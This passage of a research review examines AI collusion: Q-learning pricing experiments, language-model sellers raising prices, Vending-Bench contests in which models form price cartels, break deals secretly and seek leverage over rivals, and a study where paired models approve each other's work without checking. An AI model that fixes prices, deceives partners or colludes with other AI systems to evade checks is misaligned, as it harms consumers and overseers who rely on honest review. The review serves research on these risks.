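To see what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. This punishment was much milder than permanent competition, but it made the price cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

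They then repeated the experiment with one firm's unit cost at 1 and the other's lower:

| Low-cost firm's unit cost | Its share of sales under competition | Share of the possible extra profit that the programs earned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| 0.875 | 54.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.750 | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 0.625 | 62.7% | 78.1% |
| 0.500 | 66.2% | 75.9% |
| 0.250 | 72.2% | 71.3% |

The programs colluded even when one firm's cost was half the other's. Collusion raised the low-cost program's profit by a smaller percentage over the competitive level than the high-cost program's. At a cost of 0.5, a 20% gain for the low-cost program would correspond to a gain of about 52% for the high-cost program. Low-cost sellers also did poorly in the experiments with human participants described earlier. Calvano and colleagues attribute part of the fall in joint profit to the lack of side payments.

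A calculation using their market suggests why the low-cost program had little reason to compete. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and one firm's cost falls from 1 to 0.5. At the old prices, that firm would earn 0.53 per potential customer, compared with 0.45 under ordinary competition. If undercutting led to permanent competition, the lowest δ at which the firm would keep to the old prices would rise from about 0.26 to 0.69, still well below the programs' 0.95. Its cost would have to fall by about 86% before it earned more under competition than at the old prices.

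In the worked example, a 25% fall was enough under price competition. The difference is partly because most people in Calvano and colleagues' market buy from one of the two firms even when prices are high. With equal costs, 82% would buy at 1.80 and 94% at the competitive price, so a price war brings in few new customers. Several later experiments that test whether unequal costs break up collusion use the same kind of market, where collusion survives such differences more easily.

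Martin and colleagues used Q-learning programs that chose quantities instead of prices. They ran fourteen variants with different cost gaps between the firms. As the gap widened, the low-cost firm produced more, but the high-cost firm never shut down. It would have shut down if the programs had maximized joint profit.

A firm that uses pricing software chooses between a cooperative and a competitive strategy before the software starts, but the programs in these experiments make no such choice. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) models this decision by letting each firm choose a pricing strategy based on what its rival is likely to choose. When the firms' unit costs were 1 and 0.8, collusion no longer lasted. The low-cost firm chose a competitive strategy that adapted very little to its rival, while the high-cost firm chose strategies that allowed some cooperation but protected it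 from exploitation.

A 20% cost advantage disrupted collusion more here than a 50% advantage did in the earlier experiment, which suggests that how firms select their software can matter more than the size of the cost gap. This study is the clearest case in which the stronger side prefers to compete. But each firm knew the other's costs from the start, so the study is better evidence on whether unequal firms would start colluding than on what ends an existing agreement.

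### Language models as sellers

Q-learning takes too long to train for most real markets, but language models can set sensible prices without it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language models set prices for competing firms. After each period, each model saw both prices and its own sales. The models could not send messages, and their instructions were simply to maximize long-term profit.

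The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. Emphasizing long-term profit one more time brought the firms close to monopoly profits, while mentioning that a lower price could increase sales led to lower prices.

Fish and colleagues also found that reasoning about avoiding price wars partly explained the high prices. They returned a session to an earlier point, replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the session continue. The model then charged substantially more. Their main results also held when demand for the two products was unequal, when the firms used different pricing agents, and with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model.

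Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested differences between sellers more systematically. They used the same market as Calvano and colleagues, and most of their sellers ran on a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. The sellers had equal costs and could communicate only through their prices.

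| Pair of sellers | Average price | Amount above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one told to maximize immediate profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion | 1.78 | 21% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion considerably, but a difference in model size barely affected the price. Models of different sizes took much longer to settle, 458 rounds on average compared with 195 for two large models.

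In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. Once the smaller model was charging around 1.80, the larger one moved to about 1.75. At those prices, the larger model would earn 0.343 per potential customer and the smaller one 0.300. Each would earn 0.327 if both charged 1.80, and 0.223 under competition. The larger model therefore took a somewhat larger share of the profit without ending the collusion.

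The seller that could see its rival's past prices behaved similarly. It first tried a higher price, but its rival, which couldn't see the change, kept charging 1.60. It then settled at about 1.55 and won more of the customers. In this case the better-informed seller gained, but collusion was much weaker.

The model-size result offers only limited reassurance about agreements among AI agents. The larger model may have been better at choosing prices, but it had the same unit cost as its rival, and each would still have earned about 0.223 if the two had competed. Unlike a cheaper process, a larger model did not improve its owner's outside option in this market.

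Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a pre-trained Q-learning program. In one version, the program kept learning during the contest. Prices in that version did not stabilize within 1,000 rounds, and the lower price ended only about 8% above the competitive level. But the two sides had not established any collusion, so the program's learning could not have broken an agreement.

They repeated some of the tests five times each with GPT-5-mini, a more capable OpenAI model. Differences in patience and information again lowered prices. But two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. By the same demand formula, they would earn only about 7% more at that price than under competition, so a very high price does not always mean that collusion succeeded.

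Most of these experiments involve prices, not quotas. An exception is *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which language models decided how much of several products to make under Cournot competition. The models cooperated by dividing up the markets. Dividing markets is closer than setting prices to how AI agents might share out tasks or customers. A similar experiment could show what happens to the division when one agent becomes better at making everything.

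### Price agreements in a vending-machine contest

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gives them more freedom. In its Vending-Bench test, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them, order stock and set prices. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

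In an early cartel, the stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, organized the agreement instead of leaving it. Claude World, a fan site, says Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When running a machine alone, Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism.

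Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, sought power over its rivals as well as higher prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model's plan to make one competitor a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. Fable 5 was the only one of the three models in that contest to initiate price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

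Agreements became less reliable in the summer of 2026, when Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models used pseudonyms in their emails. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch article, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them all $1.50, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol lowered its own price to $2.14.

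That price cut lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's profit on each bottle only from 65 cents to 64, so it would have paid off even if it attracted very few extra customers. All three models paid the same for their drinks, so this was ordinary cheating, which has a different motive from cheating by a member that has outgrown its quota.

Opus 5 broke the most agreements. TechFeed, a Japanese site that also drew on TechCrunch's report, reports 11 violations by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both rivals were undercutting it. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

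The pattern resembles a strong member exploiting weaker ones, but Opus 5 may not have been much stronger. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where each model runs a machine alone, Opus 5's average balance is $11,182 (± $2,094) and GPT-5.6 Sol's is $9,619 (± $1,338), so chance could account for much of the gap. The $11,182 is a solo result, though Vending Times presents it as Opus 5's result in the contest with its rivals.

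Replacing an AI agent with a new version could end an agreement to collude even if the new version is no stronger. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, although it earned less than Opus 5 when working alone.

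None of the three models in this contest colluded, so their results give a rough idea of their outside options:

| Model | Average balance alone (six runs) | Average balance in competition (four games) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

A cartel that left each model with $9,500 would probably have earned Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 more than competition, but GPT-6 Sol about $1,000 less. Four games are too few for precise figures, and the models never bargained over such a deal. Still, the results illustrate how an equal split could fail for the reason the theory gives.

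### What a direct test would need

In all these experiments, the agents differed before any collusion began. They could therefore take their differences into account from the start, and pairs too unequal to cooperate would never have reached an agreement. The theory is about cartel members that agreed when they were more equal and must decide what to do after one of them gains an advantage. The stronger member may have to prove that its costs have fallen, while the weaker one has earlier profits to defend. Neither problem arises in the same way when the agents have been unequal all along.

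Comparing experiments with small and large cost gaps does not show how a sudden change in cost affects collusion. Calvano and colleagues found that programs with unequal costs could still earn about three-quarters of the possible extra profit from collusion, but each pair had hundreds of thousands of periods to learn prices that suited its costs. Two programs that had learned to collude with equal costs might behave very differently if one's cost then halved.

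Calvano and colleagues also tested the programs in a market where demand varied randomly from period to period. The programs still earned 80% of the possible extra profit when the variations were small and 70% when they were larger. But each change in demand affected both firms and lasted only one period, whereas a cheaper process gives one firm a lasting advantage.

The closest study is *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), in which pairs of language models checked each other's work under a reward that favored approving it. After the pairs had started to approve work without checking it, Cahyono saved their histories and resumed them under new conditions. Some pairs continued to collude after being told that the reward had stopped. Replacing one partner ended the collusion, but if the reward was still in place, it formed again with the new partner. Erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion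 in every case.

This suggests that an agent might stay in an agreement after it stops bringing a reward. If so, a cartel of language models could survive, at least for a while, a cost reduction that would break up a cartel of firms. But losing a reward is different from gaining a better alternative, and these agents were not competing for a share of anything.

Cahyono's method would work well for testing the theory. Researchers could let two sellers with equal costs agree on quotas, save the session, and then resume many copies of it, lowering one seller's costs in some copies and changing nothing in the others. If sellers broke their quotas more often in the copies with lower costs, the cost change would be the likely reason. Other versions could hide the change from the other seller, or let the two exchange messages or payments. This would help show whether sellers broke their quotas because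 the quotas were outdated or because they failed to agree on new ones.

The result would also depend on the market used in the test. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller whose cost was halved would still earn more at the old collusive prices than under ordinary competition, so a test there could find no effect even if the theory were right. With fixed quotas and Cournot competition, as in the worked example, a much smaller cost cut should be enough to make competition more profitable for that seller.

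Even a good pricing experiment would be weak evidence of how agents divide compute or influence. A seller that wins extra customers in one period usually has the same costs in the next, whereas extra compute can make an agent more capable. Sellers in these experiments also can't take one another's means of production. Fable 5's plan to make a rival dependent on its supplies is closer to a struggle over compute than price competition is.

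Punishment would also work differently among agents that share influence over a major decision. The pricing programs could see every price cut and respond in the next period, and they had many chances to learn that cheating was unprofitable. The agents might face the decision only once, and one that breaks the agreement might gain enough control to stop the others from responding.
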